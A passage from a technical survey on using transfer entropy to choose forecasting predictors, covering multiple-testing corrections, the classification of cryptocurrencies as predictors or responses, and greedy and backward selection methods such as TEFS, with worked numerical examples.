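If none of the 9,900 ordered pairs among 100 series has any transfer, testing each pair at the 5% level will still produce about 495 false links. If 200 links are real and the test detects 80% of them, it will find 160 real links and about 485 false ones, so about three-quarters of the links it finds will be false.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here 0.05/9,900, or about 0.000005. This limits the chance of reporting any false link to 5%. A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false links among those reported. The usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × (its rank)/m, and accepts all links up to that point. Its guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or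 positively dependent, which is uncertain when many pairs share a series.

For binary series with k = 1, the cost of each correction is easy to calculate. The probability that a chi-squared variable with two degrees of freedom exceeds x is e^(−x/2), so the p-value is simply e^(−N × estimate). At N = 1,000, the thresholds are:

| Rule | Largest p-value accepted | Smallest estimate accepted, nats |
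|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 0.0030 |
| False discovery rate of 5%, with 150 links accepted | 0.00076 | 0.0072 |
| Bonferroni | 0.000005 | 0.0122 |

The false discovery rate is usually the better choice for a forecaster, because a few useless candidates do limited harm if a later step can remove them, while a useful predictor that fails the first screen is not considered again.

Strict corrections for multiple testing require a lot of computation when p-values come from surrogates. To reach a p-value of 0.000005, each pair needs about 200,000 surrogates, or about two billion estimates for all 9,900 pairs. Bongiorno and Challet give this amount of computation as a reason to use the chi-squared formula when the sample is large enough for it.

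Too few surrogates can also make the correction ineffective. The library in *infomeasure-rs* defines the p-value as the share of surrogates with a higher value than the real estimate, so it can be exactly zero. With 100 surrogates per pair, the estimate for an unrelated pair has a 1 in 101 chance of exceeding all of them. About 98 of 9,900 unrelated pairs would therefore get a p-value of zero, which stays significant after any correction. Diks and Fang avoid this by adding 1 to both the count and the number of surrogates, so the lowest possible p-value with 100 surrogates is 1/101.

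### Non-stationary series

All these methods assume stationary series. If the probabilities change in both series at once, transfer entropy can be positive even when the series are unrelated. Let X and Y be independent coin tosses that come up 1 with probability 0.1 in the first half of the record and 0.9 in the second. A single value of Y doesn't settle which half it came from, so a value of X adds evidence and helps to predict Y's next value. With k = l = 1, the transfer entropy over the whole record is 0.063 nats, about 20 times the critical value for N = 1,000. Shuffled surrogates don't expose the error, because shuffling X also removes its change in probability. Using a longer history of Y would expose it, because a few more values nearly settle which half they came from.

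Splitting the record into shorter windows makes stationarity more plausible but leaves less data in each. With six states and k = 1, the bias formula gives 0.375 nats for a window of 200 observations, five times the value for 1,000.

Diks and Fang applied their test to weekly returns of six national stock indices from 1992 to 2017, and then repeated it in moving windows of 200 weeks. Over the full period, the US and German indices affected the most other markets. In the windows, links between the US and the other markets appeared and disappeared, with strong links in both directions from early 2009 to the end of 2012. Some of this variation may be due to the test missing links that exist, because the windows are short. In the simulations above, it detected weak links in at most 29% of records of 200 observations.

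For cointegrated series, they fit the linear model that includes the deviation from the long-run relation, then test the model's residuals. The transfer entropy then measures only what X adds beyond the linear model.

### Series with unbounded memory

The chi-squared test also assumes that k past values are enough, but for some series no fixed k is enough. For example, a machine's risk of failure may depend on the time since its last failure, which can be arbitrarily long. Santana and Ferreira study plug-in estimates for such series in *Concentration of empirical entropy and transfer entropy for non-regular chains*. They allow any finite number of states, and even probabilities that jump in response to differences in the very distant past.

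Their results are concentration inequalities, which limit the probability that an estimate from a finite sample misses a given value by more than a given amount. The first set requires that one can reconstruct the present state by simulating forward from a finite, random time in the past, whatever happened before it. Under that condition, the estimate is likely to be close to its own expected value, but bias may still put that expected value far above the true transfer entropy.

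Two further assumptions control the bias. Every state must always have at least some fixed, positive probability of coming next, and the dependence between parts of the series must decay exponentially with the distance between them. The estimate then concentrates around the true transfer entropy rate and converges to it as the series gets longer.

These inequalities justify using plug-in estimates on long records without assuming finite memory. They don't provide a null distribution, so they can't replace the chi-squared test or surrogates for testing whether an estimate differs from zero. Calculating a numerical error bound also requires knowing how quickly the dependence fades, which is hard to learn from the same record.

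## Sorting series into predictors and responses

When no theory settles which series to forecast and which to use as inputs, the choice has to come from the data. García-Medina and González Farías propose a rule for this choice and apply it to their 100 cryptocurrencies, with 4,533 hourly observations of each from May to November 2018. They chose transfer entropy because it is asymmetric and, in their view, better suited than the linear Granger test to nonlinear, non-Gaussian financial data. They estimate it from rank patterns (the symbolic method), which is fast, needs little tuning and has a known null distribution. Their preprint from the year before, *Determining the number of factors in a forecast model* (2019), set out the same rule without the simulations described below.

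### From pairs to roles

The procedure starts by computing the symbolic transfer entropy for every combination of predictor and response. The authors tried patterns of m = 2, 3 and 4 values, and extra delays, Δt, of 0 to 3 hours between predictor and response. They kept every transfer with a p-value below 0.10.

They then compared the two directions within each pair, using the normalised directionality index:

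d(X,Y) = [T(X→Y) − T(Y→X)] / [T(X→Y) + T(Y→X)]

The index d(X,Y) is 1 if information flows only from X to Y, −1 if it flows only from Y to X, and 0 if the two transfers are equal. In the binary chain, T(X→Y) is 0.053 nats and T(Y→X) is 0.164 nats, so d(X,Y) is −0.51.

If d(X,Y) is positive, the authors draw an arrow from X to Y. Each pair gets at most one arrow, which they say avoids the ambiguity of two arrows with different weights. A series with more outgoing than incoming arrows is a predictor. Any other series, including one with equal numbers of each, is a response.

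Here is the rule at work on four invented series:

| Pair | First to second, nats | Second to first, nats | Index | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.50 | A→B |
| A, C | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.20 | A→C |
| A, D | 0.020 | 0 | 1.00 | A→D |
| B, C | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.60 | B→C |
| B, D | 0.004 | 0.006 | −0.20 | D→B |
| C, D | 0.004 | 0.005 | −0.11 | D→C |

A has three outgoing arrows and no incoming ones, and D has two outgoing and one incoming, so both are predictors. B has one outgoing and two incoming, and C has three incoming, so both are responses. The forecast model would predict B and C from A and D. It would not use B to predict C, although the transfer from B to C is by far the largest in the table.

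### Two simulations against the Granger test

To justify using transfer entropy, the authors simulated two systems with known links, each 2,048 steps long, and tested every pair at the 1% level. In the first system, P drives both Q and R:

Pₜ₊₁ = 0.7Pₜ + shock

Qₜ₊₁ = 0.3Qₜ + 0.5Qₜ₋₁Pₜ + shock

Rₜ₊₁ = 0.3Rₜ + 0.5Rₜ₋₁Pₜ + shock

Symbolic transfer entropy found exactly the two true links. The linear Granger test missed both and reported two false ones, from Q to R and from R to Q. The Granger test missed P's influence because a high value of P raises Q when Qₜ₋₁ is positive and lowers it when Qₜ₋₁ is negative, so P has no linear effect on average. The false links probably arise because P makes Q and R volatile at the same times, which the standard test doesn't allow for.

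The second system has ten linear series in two separate blocks of five. Each series depends on its own previous value with coefficient 0.9. It also depends on the next series in its block with coefficient 0.7 and on the one after that with 0.3, where those exist. This makes 14 true links between different series.

| | Symbolic transfer entropy | Linear Granger test |
|---|---|---|
| True links found | 12 | 14 |
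| True links missed | 2 | 0 |
| False links reported | 10 | 21 |
| False links between the blocks | No | Yes |

The paper concludes that transfer entropy did better because it kept the blocks separate and reported fewer false links. A forecaster might still prefer the Granger test for a first screen, since it missed no true links.

The comparison also put the Granger test at a disadvantage by using one lag, which is right for a model of all ten series together but too few for a model of two. For example, the fourth and ninth series are independent of each other, but using a single lag leaves autocorrelation in the errors, which raises the large-sample probability of a false link between them from 1% to about 13%. Choosing the number of lags separately for each pair would probably have removed many of the links between blocks.

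Both methods tested only pairs of series, so some of the "false" links within a block are useful for forecasting. The fifth series affects the first through the series in between, so adding its past improves a forecast of the first based only on the first's own past. Even the first series helps to predict the second, because it contains information about the second's other drivers. Of the 26 ordered pairs within blocks that have no direct link, 18 have a positive pairwise transfer entropy for reasons like these. Pairwise tests can't show whether such predictors become redundant once the model includes the direct drivers.

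The paper reports one set of detected links per method rather than error rates over repeated runs, so the counts could easily change with new random shocks. The first simulation is more convincing than the second because the linear test is bound to miss P's influence no matter how many times one repeats the run.

### What the rule found in cryptocurrencies

The number of transfers that passed the test depended strongly on the settings:

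| Pattern length m | Δt = 0 | Δt = 1 | Δt = 2 | Δt = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,221 | 7,756 | 1,289 | 1,240 |
| 3 | 6,345 | 7,067 | 4,701 | 1,070 |
| 4 | 736 | 1,069 | 1,342 | 1,013 |

García-Medina and González Farías count these out of 10,000 combinations, which include each coin paired with itself. They chose a delay of Δt = 1 and a pattern length of m = 3. A pattern length of 2 kept more relations at the same delay, but the total transfer was only 19.7 bits, compared with 118.1 bits for a length of 3.

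At the chosen setting, the rule classified 49 series as predictors and 51 as responses. The predictors included Ethereum, Neo, Dash and Monero, and the responses included Bitcoin, Ripple and Litecoin. The ten series with the most incoming arrows were all coins, which work like money. Eight of the ten series with the most outgoing arrows were tokens, which projects issue on an existing blockchain such as Ethereum's.

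The finding that small tokens lead Bitcoin is surprising, and it may be an artifact of the price data. The prices came from CoinMarketCap, which averages across exchanges. García-Medina and Hernández (2020), in *Network Analysis of Multivariate Transfer Entropy of Cryptocurrencies in Times of Turbulence*, use the same provider and caution that these averages are not traded prices, which would be a problem for trading applications. If some averages update more slowly than others, a coin's quoted price could lag the market even when its traded price does not.

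### How much of this could be chance?

With a threshold of 0.10, about 1,000 of 10,000 unrelated combinations would pass. Seven of the twelve counts in the table are between 736 and 1,342, so those seven settings show little sign of transfer.

The sizes of the transfers allow a second, rough check, which the paper does not make. It uses the bias formula from the previous section, with d about 2, 60 and 1,656 for overlapping patterns of 2, 3 and 4 values. Unrelated pairs that pass the test by luck will have estimates above the expected bias, and the chi-squared distribution gives their average. All the figures below are in bits:

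| m | Expected bias | Average for unrelated pairs that pass | Observed average, Δt = 1 | Observed average, Δt = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.0011 | 0.0025 | 0.0011 |
| 3 | 0.0096 | 0.0128 | 0.0167 | 0.0129 |
| 4 | 0.264 | 0.280 | 0.329 | 0.329 |

At Δt = 3, the averages for m = 2 and m = 3 are almost exactly what chance alone would produce. For m = 4 they are higher than the formula predicts, but the formula is unreliable there because each of the 576 pairs of histories has only about eight observations. The average for m = 4 is also the same at all four delays, to within 0.001 bits, as noise would produce but a real influence that fades within hours would not.

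The chosen setting is much more reliable. It finds 7,067 relations, far more than chance would give. If the test has the correct false positive rate, at most about 330 of them, or 5%, are false, so the lenient threshold does little harm here.

But the total transfer is a poor reason for preferring m = 3. Of the 118.1 bits, about 67.5 are expected bias, compared with 2.5 of the 19.7 bits for m = 2. With the bias subtracted, the total for m = 3 is still larger, but by a factor of three instead of six. Without the requirement of many relations, the same criterion would have chosen m = 4 and Δt = 2, where the total is 442 bits and the number of relations is close to that expected by chance.

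### What the arrows leave out

Two coins can have significant transfers in both directions, but the rule draws an arrow only for the stronger one. The 100 coins form 4,950 pairs, so if 7,067 transfers passed the test, at least 2,000 pairs must have passed in both directions, and the rule drops a significant transfer from each.

The direction of the arrow can also be nearly random. The average transfer at the chosen setting is about 0.007 bits after the bias is subtracted. If two transfers of this size are truly equal, the difference between their estimates has a standard error of roughly 0.004 bits. The authors test whether each transfer is zero but not whether the two differ, so an arrow based on a tiny difference counts as much as any other.

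Bias also pulls the index toward zero, because it adds similar amounts to both transfers. Suppose the true values are 0.012 and 0.002 bits, which give an index of 0.71. With a bias of 0.0096 bits in each direction, the index falls to 0.30. This doesn't affect the rule, which uses only the sign, but it makes the size of the index a poor measure of how one-sided a relation is.

The rule would also split the series into two roughly equal groups if the direction of each arrow were random. Every arrow is outgoing for one cryptocurrency and incoming for another, so they can't all be predictors. The split of 49 and 51 is therefore no evidence that there are two kinds of cryptocurrency.

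The authors take the network's clusters as further validation of their rule. They divided the graph by maximising modularity, which measures how many more arrows fall inside clusters than one would expect from the number of arrows at each node. This gave three clusters, one with 84% of the predictors and another with 82% of the responses. With m = 2 there were two clusters, one with 88% of the predictors and the other with 90% of the responses.

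The agreement is largely built in. Suppose that every pair has exactly one arrow, and let Dᵢ be the number of outgoing minus incoming arrows for coin i. Putting coins i and j in the same cluster then changes the modularity, before dividing by the number of arrows, by

0.01 + DᵢDⱼ/9,900

The product DᵢDⱼ is positive if both coins have more outgoing than incoming arrows, or if both have fewer. Modularity therefore groups coins by the sign of D, as the rule does. The actual graph is not quite complete, but at least 70% of the pairs have an arrow. An independent check would need other data, such as a later period.

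### Keeping the magnitudes

Other studies label series by how much information they send and receive rather than by counting arrows. *Ranking Causal Influence of Financial Markets via Directed Information Graphs* (Diamandis, Murin and Goldsmith, 2018) ranks stock indices by net flow, the total information a series sends minus the total it receives. *The dynamic of information-driven coordination phenomena* (2015) uses a similar measure outside finance to find which places were driving others during events such as the Spanish 15M protests. It rescales each place's net flow so that the strongest driver scores 1 and the most strongly driven place scores −1, and recalculates the scores as the event unfolds.

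In the four-series example, the net flows are +0.044 nats for A, +0.128 for B, −0.155 for C and −0.017 for D. B becomes the strongest source and D becomes a receiver, so two of the four roles change. The arrow rule had made D a predictor because of differences of 0.002 and 0.001 nats.

Yue, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Information flow networks of Chinese stock market sectors*, keep the magnitude in a different way. For each pair of 28 sectors, they draw an arrow whose direction is given by the sign of T(X→Y) − T(Y→X) and whose weight is the size of that difference. They then select the tree of 27 arrows that connects all the sectors with the greatest total weight. In daily returns from 2000 to 2017, the "composite" sector was the source of information flow in the market and non-bank finance was the sink.

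Taking the difference removes the bias only if it is equal in both directions, which is doubtful here. Yue and colleagues divide each sector's range of returns into 15 bins of equal width. If one sector's returns occupy *a* bins and another's occupy *b*, the expected bias of the transfer into the first is about *a*/*b* times that of the transfer into the second. Daily price limits give all the sectors nearly the same range, and non-bank finance is the most volatile, so its returns spread over more bins. It may look like a receiver partly because of the larger bias this produces.

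Which series are labelled predictors and which responses can also depend on when markets open and close. Kwon and Yang (2008), in *Information flow between stock indices*, analysed 25 national indices from 2000 to 2007, sorting each day's return into one of three states. The American markets sent the most information and the Asia-Pacific markets received the most, while shuffled data showed almost no transfer. But Tokyo closes before New York opens on the same date, so a one-day lag captures news from New York that reaches Tokyo on the next date but misses news from Tokyo that reaches New York on the same date. Someone forecasting New York's return before the market opens should therefore shift Tokyo's series by a day to include its same-date return, as with any input that is available early.

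Some networks may contain few real links to label. Kang (2026), in *Information Propagation Across Investor Types*, calculated transfer entropy between 100 Korean stocks using daily purchases by foreign, institutional and individual investors. After controlling the false discovery rate at 5%, 45, 50 and 79 of the 9,900 possible links survived in the three networks. That is far fewer than the 7,067 for cryptocurrencies, and most may be due to chance. With only 200 surrogates per pair, about 49 unrelated pairs in each network would exceed all their surrogates by chance, and these would pass the correction if their p-values were counted as zero.

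Kang also tested whether a stock's number of outgoing links helped to predict returns, by letting that number strengthen or weaken each of six trading signals. Only one of the six interactions was significant, and only barely. Adding the network to a portfolio strategy raised annual returns by less than 0.01 percentage points. The early paper *Transfer Entropy Analysis of the Stock Market* had used the direction of transfer to identify market-leading companies, but Kang's results suggest that knowing which companies are "leaders" does not necessarily help an investor.

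### Should a series have only one role?

Net flow still doesn't distinguish a series with no flow in either direction from one with large flows in both, and the second kind seems to be common. In *Time-dependent weighted directed networks of cryptocurrency interaction from high-frequency returns*, Shukla, Peyyala and Chakraborty (2026) ran linear Granger tests on one-minute returns for every pair of coins on the Kraken exchange. They tested each of 275 weeks from January 2020 to March 2025 separately, with a false discovery rate of 5%. For each coin, they summed Geweke's F separately over its significant outgoing and incoming links.

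Coins with strong outgoing links also tended to have strong incoming ones. In the week of 24–30 March 2025, the logarithm of a coin's incoming total accounted for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of its outgoing total. Adding trading volume to the regression hardly changed this result, so volume did not explain the relationship. A strict split into predictors and responses would mean not forecasting some of the coins that are easiest to predict and not using some of the most useful inputs.

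The roles also change over time. Ethereum had the highest outgoing total throughout, which agrees with its role as a predictor in the 2018 data. But Bitcoin's influence gradually declined, and 17 different coins appeared in the top five. These results suggest that roles estimated over six months may not last for years. They don't directly contradict the 2018 roles, because Shukla and colleagues used a linear test, shorter intervals and traded prices.

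A vector autoregression avoids the problem by letting every series be both predictor and response. To forecast a given response Y, the forecaster only needs to know whether T(X→Y) is large enough to be useful, even if T(Y→X) is larger. The directionality index is useful for describing which of two series leads, or for choosing a few series to forecast using the rest when the model requires predictors and responses to be separate groups.

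### The regression that follows

García-Medina and González Farías do need separate groups, because their model predicts all the responses together from all the predictors:

Yₜ₊₁ = μ + CXₜ + ε

Here Y is the list of 51 response returns, X the list of 49 predictor returns, and C a table of 2,499 coefficients. This is a reduced-rank regression, which limits C to a small number of factors. Each factor is a weighted combination of the predictors that forecasts a weighted combination of the responses. The weights come from canonical correlation analysis, which finds the pairs of combinations with the highest correlation. A test from random matrix theory then determines how many of these correlations are too high to be due to chance.

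The test kept 36 factors at the 1% level, accounting for 93.59% of the variance. This percentage is a share of the total over all 49 possible factors, not of the movement in hourly returns. With 36 factors, C still has 2,304 free coefficients, so the reduction is slight. In their preprint, García-Medina and González-Farías had found only six factors in the same data, which would leave 564 coefficients. Their published version uses a regularised calculation because some of the series were nearly collinear, which made the standard calculation unstable. They regard 36 as an upper limit, since the test assumes Gaussian data and heavy tails could make the true number smaller.

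The regression model is poorly matched to the method used to select its variables. Transfer entropy measures what X adds to Y's own past, but the regression leaves out Y's past. A predictor may therefore have a large coefficient only because it is a proxy for a recent value of the response. The regression is also linear, so it can't capture the nonlinear relations that were a main reason for preferring transfer entropy. The first simulation shows both problems. Symbolic transfer entropy correctly identifies P as a predictor of Q, but P's effect depends on Qₜ₋₁, and in a regression of Qₜ₊₁ on Pₜ alone, the true coefficient is zero. Selecting P would improve the forecast only if the model included the product Qₜ₋₁Pₜ or was flexible enough to learn it.

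The paper reports no forecast errors, either for its chosen predictors or for an alternative such as the responses' own past. The authors say they were concerned with the number of factors and the selection of variables, not predictive precision, and they leave out-of-sample analysis to future work. They refit the factors in moving four-week windows but kept the predictor and response roles they had estimated from the full six months. A forecast test would have to assign the roles again from each training period alone, because roles estimated from the full sample would let future information into the model.

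## Choosing a set of predictors for one response

When the response is given, the simplest way to choose predictors is to calculate T(X→Y) for every candidate and keep those with the highest values. This treats each candidate as if it were the only predictor in the model. But a forecast combines its predictors, and the best set does not always include the candidates that score highest individually.

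### Redundancy, synergy and indirect links

Take the response

Yₜ₊₁ = 0.5Yₜ + 0.5Aₜ + 0.3Bₜ + εₜ₊₁

where A, B and ε are independent standard Gaussian draws. A third candidate, C, is an exact copy of A, such as the same temperature record from another supplier. The Gaussian formula gives 0.103 nats for A, 0.103 for C and 0.035 for B. A forecaster who wants two predictors and follows this ranking picks A and C, although C adds nothing once A is in the model. A and B together transfer 0.146 nats and cut the mean squared error to 1.00, compared with 1.09 for A and C. The information that A and C share is redundancy.

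Synergy is information that predictors provide only in combination. *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) uses a time-series version of the earlier two-coin example, in which Yₜ₊₁ is 1 exactly when the coins Aₜ and Bₜ differ (their "exclusive-or"). Each coin alone transfers no information to Y, so a pairwise ranking puts both at the bottom. Together they transfer one bit (0.693 nats), which is all of Y's uncertainty.

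Pairwise transfer entropy can also select a series that affects Y only through another one. Let X consist of independent standard Gaussian draws, and let

Zₜ₊₁ = Xₜ + shock

Yₜ₊₁ = Zₜ + shock

where the shocks also have variance 1. With two lags of X, T(X→Y) is 0.203 nats, because X two steps back helps to predict Y. Once Z is in the model, X adds nothing. *Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings* (2015) reports the same effect in simulations, with positive transfer between units that have no direct link.

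A common driver has a similar effect. Suppose D affects X after one step and Y after two:

Xₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + shock

Yₜ₊₁ = Dₜ₋₁ + shock

X then reflects D's value one step before Y does, so T(X→Y) is 0.144 nats even though X has no influence on Y. Albany and Boston are an example, with the approaching weather as D. If the model already includes D, adding X does not improve the forecast of Y.

### Conditional transfer entropy and the chain rule

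In all four examples, the forecaster needs to know what a candidate adds to the predictors already chosen. This is the conditional transfer entropy, T(X→Y|Z), with the chosen predictors as Z. The chain rule for mutual information then splits the joint transfer from two predictors:

T({A,B}→Y) = T(A→Y) + T(B→Y|A) = T(B→Y) + T(A→Y|B)

The total is the same in either order, but each predictor's share can change. The table gives the values in nats.

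| Example | T(A→Y) | T(B→Y) | T(A→Y given B) | T(B→Y given A) | Joint transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies (B is the copy) | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0 | 0 | 0.103 |
| Exclusive-or of two coins | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Chain (A is X, B is Z) | 0.203 | 0.549 | 0 | 0.347 | 0.549 |
| Common driver (A is X, B is D) | 0.144 | 0.347 | 0 | 0.203 | 0.347 |

Conditioning on B removes the information about Y that A and B share (redundancy) and adds the information that only their combination gives (synergy). The difference T(A→Y|B) − T(A→Y) is synergy minus redundancy, which is −0.103 nats for the copies and +0.693 nats for the coins. When a pair has both, they partly cancel in this difference, and James and colleagues note that researchers have no generally accepted way to measure them separately. Variable selection doesn't require separating them, because the conditional transfer entropy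 gives the gain from adding A when B is already a predictor.

Faes, Kugiumtzis and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the decomposition of predictive information in multivariate systems*, extend the sum to include Y's own past. Everything that the past reveals about Yₜ₊₁ is the active information storage of Y, plus the transfer from Z, plus the transfer from X given Z. One of the systems they analyse has Z affecting Y both directly and through X. A simple version is

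Xₜ₊₁ = Zₜ + shock

Yₜ₊₁ = 0.5Xₜ + 0.5Zₜ + shock

where Z and the shocks are independent with variance 1. The three parts are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.11 nats, which add up to 0.28. Y has some storage even though its equation contains no past value of Y, because each value of Z reaches Y twice, one step apart. Storage can therefore come from the predictors, and it may rise when a predictor's influence grows.

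### Splitting the transfer over lags

The chain rule also splits T(X→Y) into one term per lag of X. *Quantifying Causal Coupling Strength* (Runge, Heitzig and colleagues, 2012) does this by conditioning each lag on all older values of X. It warns that a term can be positive even at a lag where X has no direct effect.

The earlier Gaussian pair with a slow X shows how large this effect can be. Yₜ₊₁ depends on Xₜ, and each value of X is 0.9 times the previous one plus a shock. With long histories, the total transfer is 0.073 nats. If we condition lag 1 on the older values, we attribute only 0.023 nats to it and the other 0.050 to lags 2 and above, none of which directly affects Y. If we start from the newest value instead, we attribute all 0.073 nats to lag 1 and none to the older lags.

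We should therefore choose lags by how much information each one adds when all the others are already in the model. Here lag 1 adds 0.023 nats and the rest add nothing, so we keep only lag 1. The added information is hard to estimate when there are many variables. With ten series and five lags, Runge and colleagues count 51 dimensions, far too many for a general estimator with a record of ordinary length.

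### Greedy forward selection

There are too many possible sets to check them all. A hundred series with five lags each give 495 candidate inputs for one response, not counting its own past, and 2⁴⁹⁵ possible sets. Greedy selection instead adds one input at a time, choosing the one that provides the most information about the response beyond what the selected inputs already provide. It conditions only on the selected inputs, so the number of dimensions stays small.

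Novelli, Wollstadt and colleagues (2019), in *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing*, use four steps:

1. Select lags of Y itself, one at a time, until no further lag adds significant information.
2. Select lags of the other series in the same way, conditioning on everything selected so far.
3. Remove any selected lag of another series that is no longer significant given the rest, starting with the weakest.
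4. Test the joint transfer from all the remaining inputs, and reject the whole set if it isn't significant.

An ordinary significance test would be too lenient, because the procedure always tests the highest of many estimates. Novelli and colleagues therefore use a maximum-statistic test. They repeatedly make surrogates of every remaining candidate, record the highest surrogate estimate each time, and compare the highest estimate from the real data with these maxima. Selection stops when that estimate is not significant.

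With 495 candidates and an overall level of 0.001, the maximum-statistic test is about as strict as testing each candidate separately at 0.000002. Separate surrogate tests at that level would need about 500,000 surrogates per candidate, but the maximum-statistic test needs only about 1,000.

The removal step matters because a predictor chosen early can become redundant. Let Yₜ₊₁ = Aₜ + Bₜ + ε, where the three terms are independent and each has variance 1, and let M be a measurement of A + B with error variance 0.5. M enters first because it transfers 0.381 nats, compared with 0.203 each for A and B. A then adds 0.024 nats and B adds 0.144. With A and B both in the set, M contributes nothing, so the removal step drops it. In a short record, the search might stop at M because 0.024 nats is hard to distinguish from zero. Novelli and colleagues credit Sun, Taylor and Bollt with proving that the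 selected network may not converge to the true one without such a step.

Tests of the procedure used simulated linear and chaotic networks of 10 to 100 series, with an average of three drivers per series. With 10,000 observations, average precision (the share of selected links that were real) and average recall (the share of real links selected) both exceeded 98%. With 1,000 observations or fewer, precision stayed that high, but the procedure missed more of the real links, especially in large networks.

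With 1,000 observations, raising the significance level from 0.001 towards 0.05 increased recall, on average, by more than five times as much as it reduced precision. With only 100 observations, it reduced precision by more than five times as much as it increased recall. A forecaster with a record of moderate length may therefore want a higher significance level than the default.

These simulations favour the method because every driver is observed and each series has few drivers. They also test whether the procedure finds the right links, not whether it improves forecasts.

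Shahsavari Baboukani and colleagues propose a stopping rule based on prediction error, which is closer to a forecaster's aim. They predict Y from its nearest neighbours in the record and stop adding inputs when the latest one no longer reduces the squared error by a set amount. They also rank candidates by both how much new information they add and how much they improve the prediction. In simulations, they report higher accuracy than existing greedy methods.

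### When greedy selection misses synergy

Greedy selection fails on the exclusive-or example. Neither coin alone transfers any information to the response, so no candidate is significant in the second step and the search stops without selecting either coin. Conditioning on one coin would reveal the synergy, but the search would have to select that coin first.

Novelli and colleagues assume that purely synergistic links are unlikely in noisy systems. This is reasonable because the failure requires an exact balance. If coin A lands heads 60% of the time and B is still fair, T(B→Y) is 0.020 nats, which a single test with 1,000 observations would easily detect. The search then selects B first, and A adds another 0.673 nats. But if A lands heads 52% of the time, T(B→Y) is only 0.0008 nats, and the search would usually stop before finding either coin. The search can therefore also fail when synergy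 is nearly perfect, especially in short records.

Testing pairs of candidates would solve this example, but 495 candidates form 122,265 pairs, and a search over pairs could miss a dependence on three coins in the same way. It is more practical to test a few pairs that theory suggests.

### Backward elimination

Backward elimination starts with every candidate in the model and repeatedly removes the one with the lowest transfer given all the others. It keeps both coins in the exclusive-or example, since each contributes 0.693 nats when the other is present. With two copies of one driver, it removes one, which makes the other necessary. The transfers must be recalculated after each removal, because both copies initially have a conditional transfer of zero, and removing them together would leave the driver out of the model.

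Estimation in backward elimination is hardest at the start, when the procedure conditions on every series at once. Forward selection is therefore usually safer with many candidates and little data, and backward elimination is better when there are few candidates and synergy is plausible.

### A bound on the loss from discarded series

Bonetti, Metelli and Restelli (2023), in *Causal Feature Selection via Transfer Entropy*, connect both procedures to forecast error. Their method, Transfer Entropy Feature Selection (TEFS), treats all the lags of a series as one candidate. Let σ² be the lowest mean squared error possible with every series, and let B be the largest absolute value that Y can take. They prove that

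lowest error with the kept series ≤ σ² + 2B² × T(discarded→Y | kept)

The proof has three steps:

- Dropping series raises the lowest mean squared error by the average squared difference between the two best forecasts, which are the means of Y with and without those series.
- Because Y never exceeds B in size, the difference between two means is at most B times the total absolute difference between the two distributions.
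- By Pinsker's inequality, the square of that total difference is at most twice the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The average divergence is the conditional transfer entropy, which gives the factor 2B².

The bound can be tight. Let Y take the values 1 and −1, and let it match the previous value of a fair coin X with probability 0.7. Dropping X raises the mean squared error from 0.84 to 1, an increase of 0.16. The transfer entropy is 0.082 nats and B is 1, so the bound on this increase is 0.165.

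The bound is loose when Y rarely comes near its extremes. In the earlier example Yₜ₊₁ = 0.5Yₜ + 0.5Xₜ + ε, where X is independent from step to step, dropping X raises the error by 0.25. Capping Y at ±4 would hardly change the series, but the bound would then allow an increase of about 3.6, more than twice Y's whole variance. A small transfer entropy still means that dropping X raises the error only slightly, but the bound isn't an estimate of that increase.

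For classification, the corresponding limit on the increase in error rate is √(2T). In the example with values 1 and −1, dropping X raises the error rate by 20 percentage points, from 30% to 50%, which is within the limit of 41 points.

At each step, backward TEFS removes the series with the lowest conditional transfer and adds that transfer to a running total. By the chain rule, the total is the joint transfer from all the removed series. If it stays below δ/(2B²), the error can't rise by more than δ. The printed algorithm checks the total before each removal, so the last removal can push the total past the limit. The guarantee holds only if the check includes the transfer from the series about to be removed.

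Forward TEFS repeatedly adds the series with the highest conditional transfer entropy until the running total reaches Δ/(2B²). The forecaster chooses Δ according to how much information they want. Unlike the procedure of Novelli and colleagues, forward TEFS has no significance test, so it can add useless series when Δ is high.

Bonetti and colleagues also give a bound for estimated transfer entropy, but it includes an extra term that shrinks very slowly as the sample size n grows. With five series, three lags of each and three lags of Y, part of that term falls at best in proportion to n^(−1/20). At that rate, halving that part would take about a million times as much data.

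### How TEFS compares with its rivals

They compared TEFS with PCMCI, a causal discovery method that tests each lagged link while conditioning on the likely drivers of both series. They also compared it with a method that selected series by conditional mutual information without conditioning on Y's past. The simulations had linear links, 300 observations and ten runs per setting. Each cell below gives the share of true links found, followed by the share of absent links wrongly reported.

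| Variables | Forward TEFS | Backward TEFS | PCMCI | Forward selection without Y's past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 10% | 50%, 100% |
| 5 | 93%, 0% | 93%, 0% | 67%, 40% | 47%, 50% |
| 10 | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 97%, 66% | 67%, 1% |
| 100 | 100%, 0% | 90%, 29% | 73%, 18% | 67%, 1% |

The last row shows the expected weakness of backward elimination with many candidates. PCMCI's false positive rates are much higher than a well-calibrated test should produce. The simulations used real weather records for the series without drivers, and trends or seasons in those records may have violated PCMCI's assumptions.

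TEFS was less reliable when the strengths of the links changed. In one of five random settings with ten variables, forward TEFS found none of the true links, while backward TEFS found 97% of them. The paper does not explain this result, but forward selection can fail this way when drivers' effects cancel out unless the model includes them together.

Bonetti and colleagues then forecast the health of vegetation in parts of Italy's Po River basin from weekly temperature and precipitation, training on 639 weeks and testing on 228. They also used a public benchmark of five variables. The table gives the share of variance that a linear regression explained in the test period (R²), with the number of selected series in brackets. TEFS means the forward version. The last column gives the best result among linear and nonlinear versions of PCMCI and of FullCI, a related test that conditions on all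 the series.

| Data | Lags | Y's own past | TEFS | Best PCMCI or FullCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetation, 5 candidates | 1 | 0.28 | 0.44 (2) | 0.45 (3) |
| | 2 | 0.28 | 0.42 (2) | 0.47 (4) |
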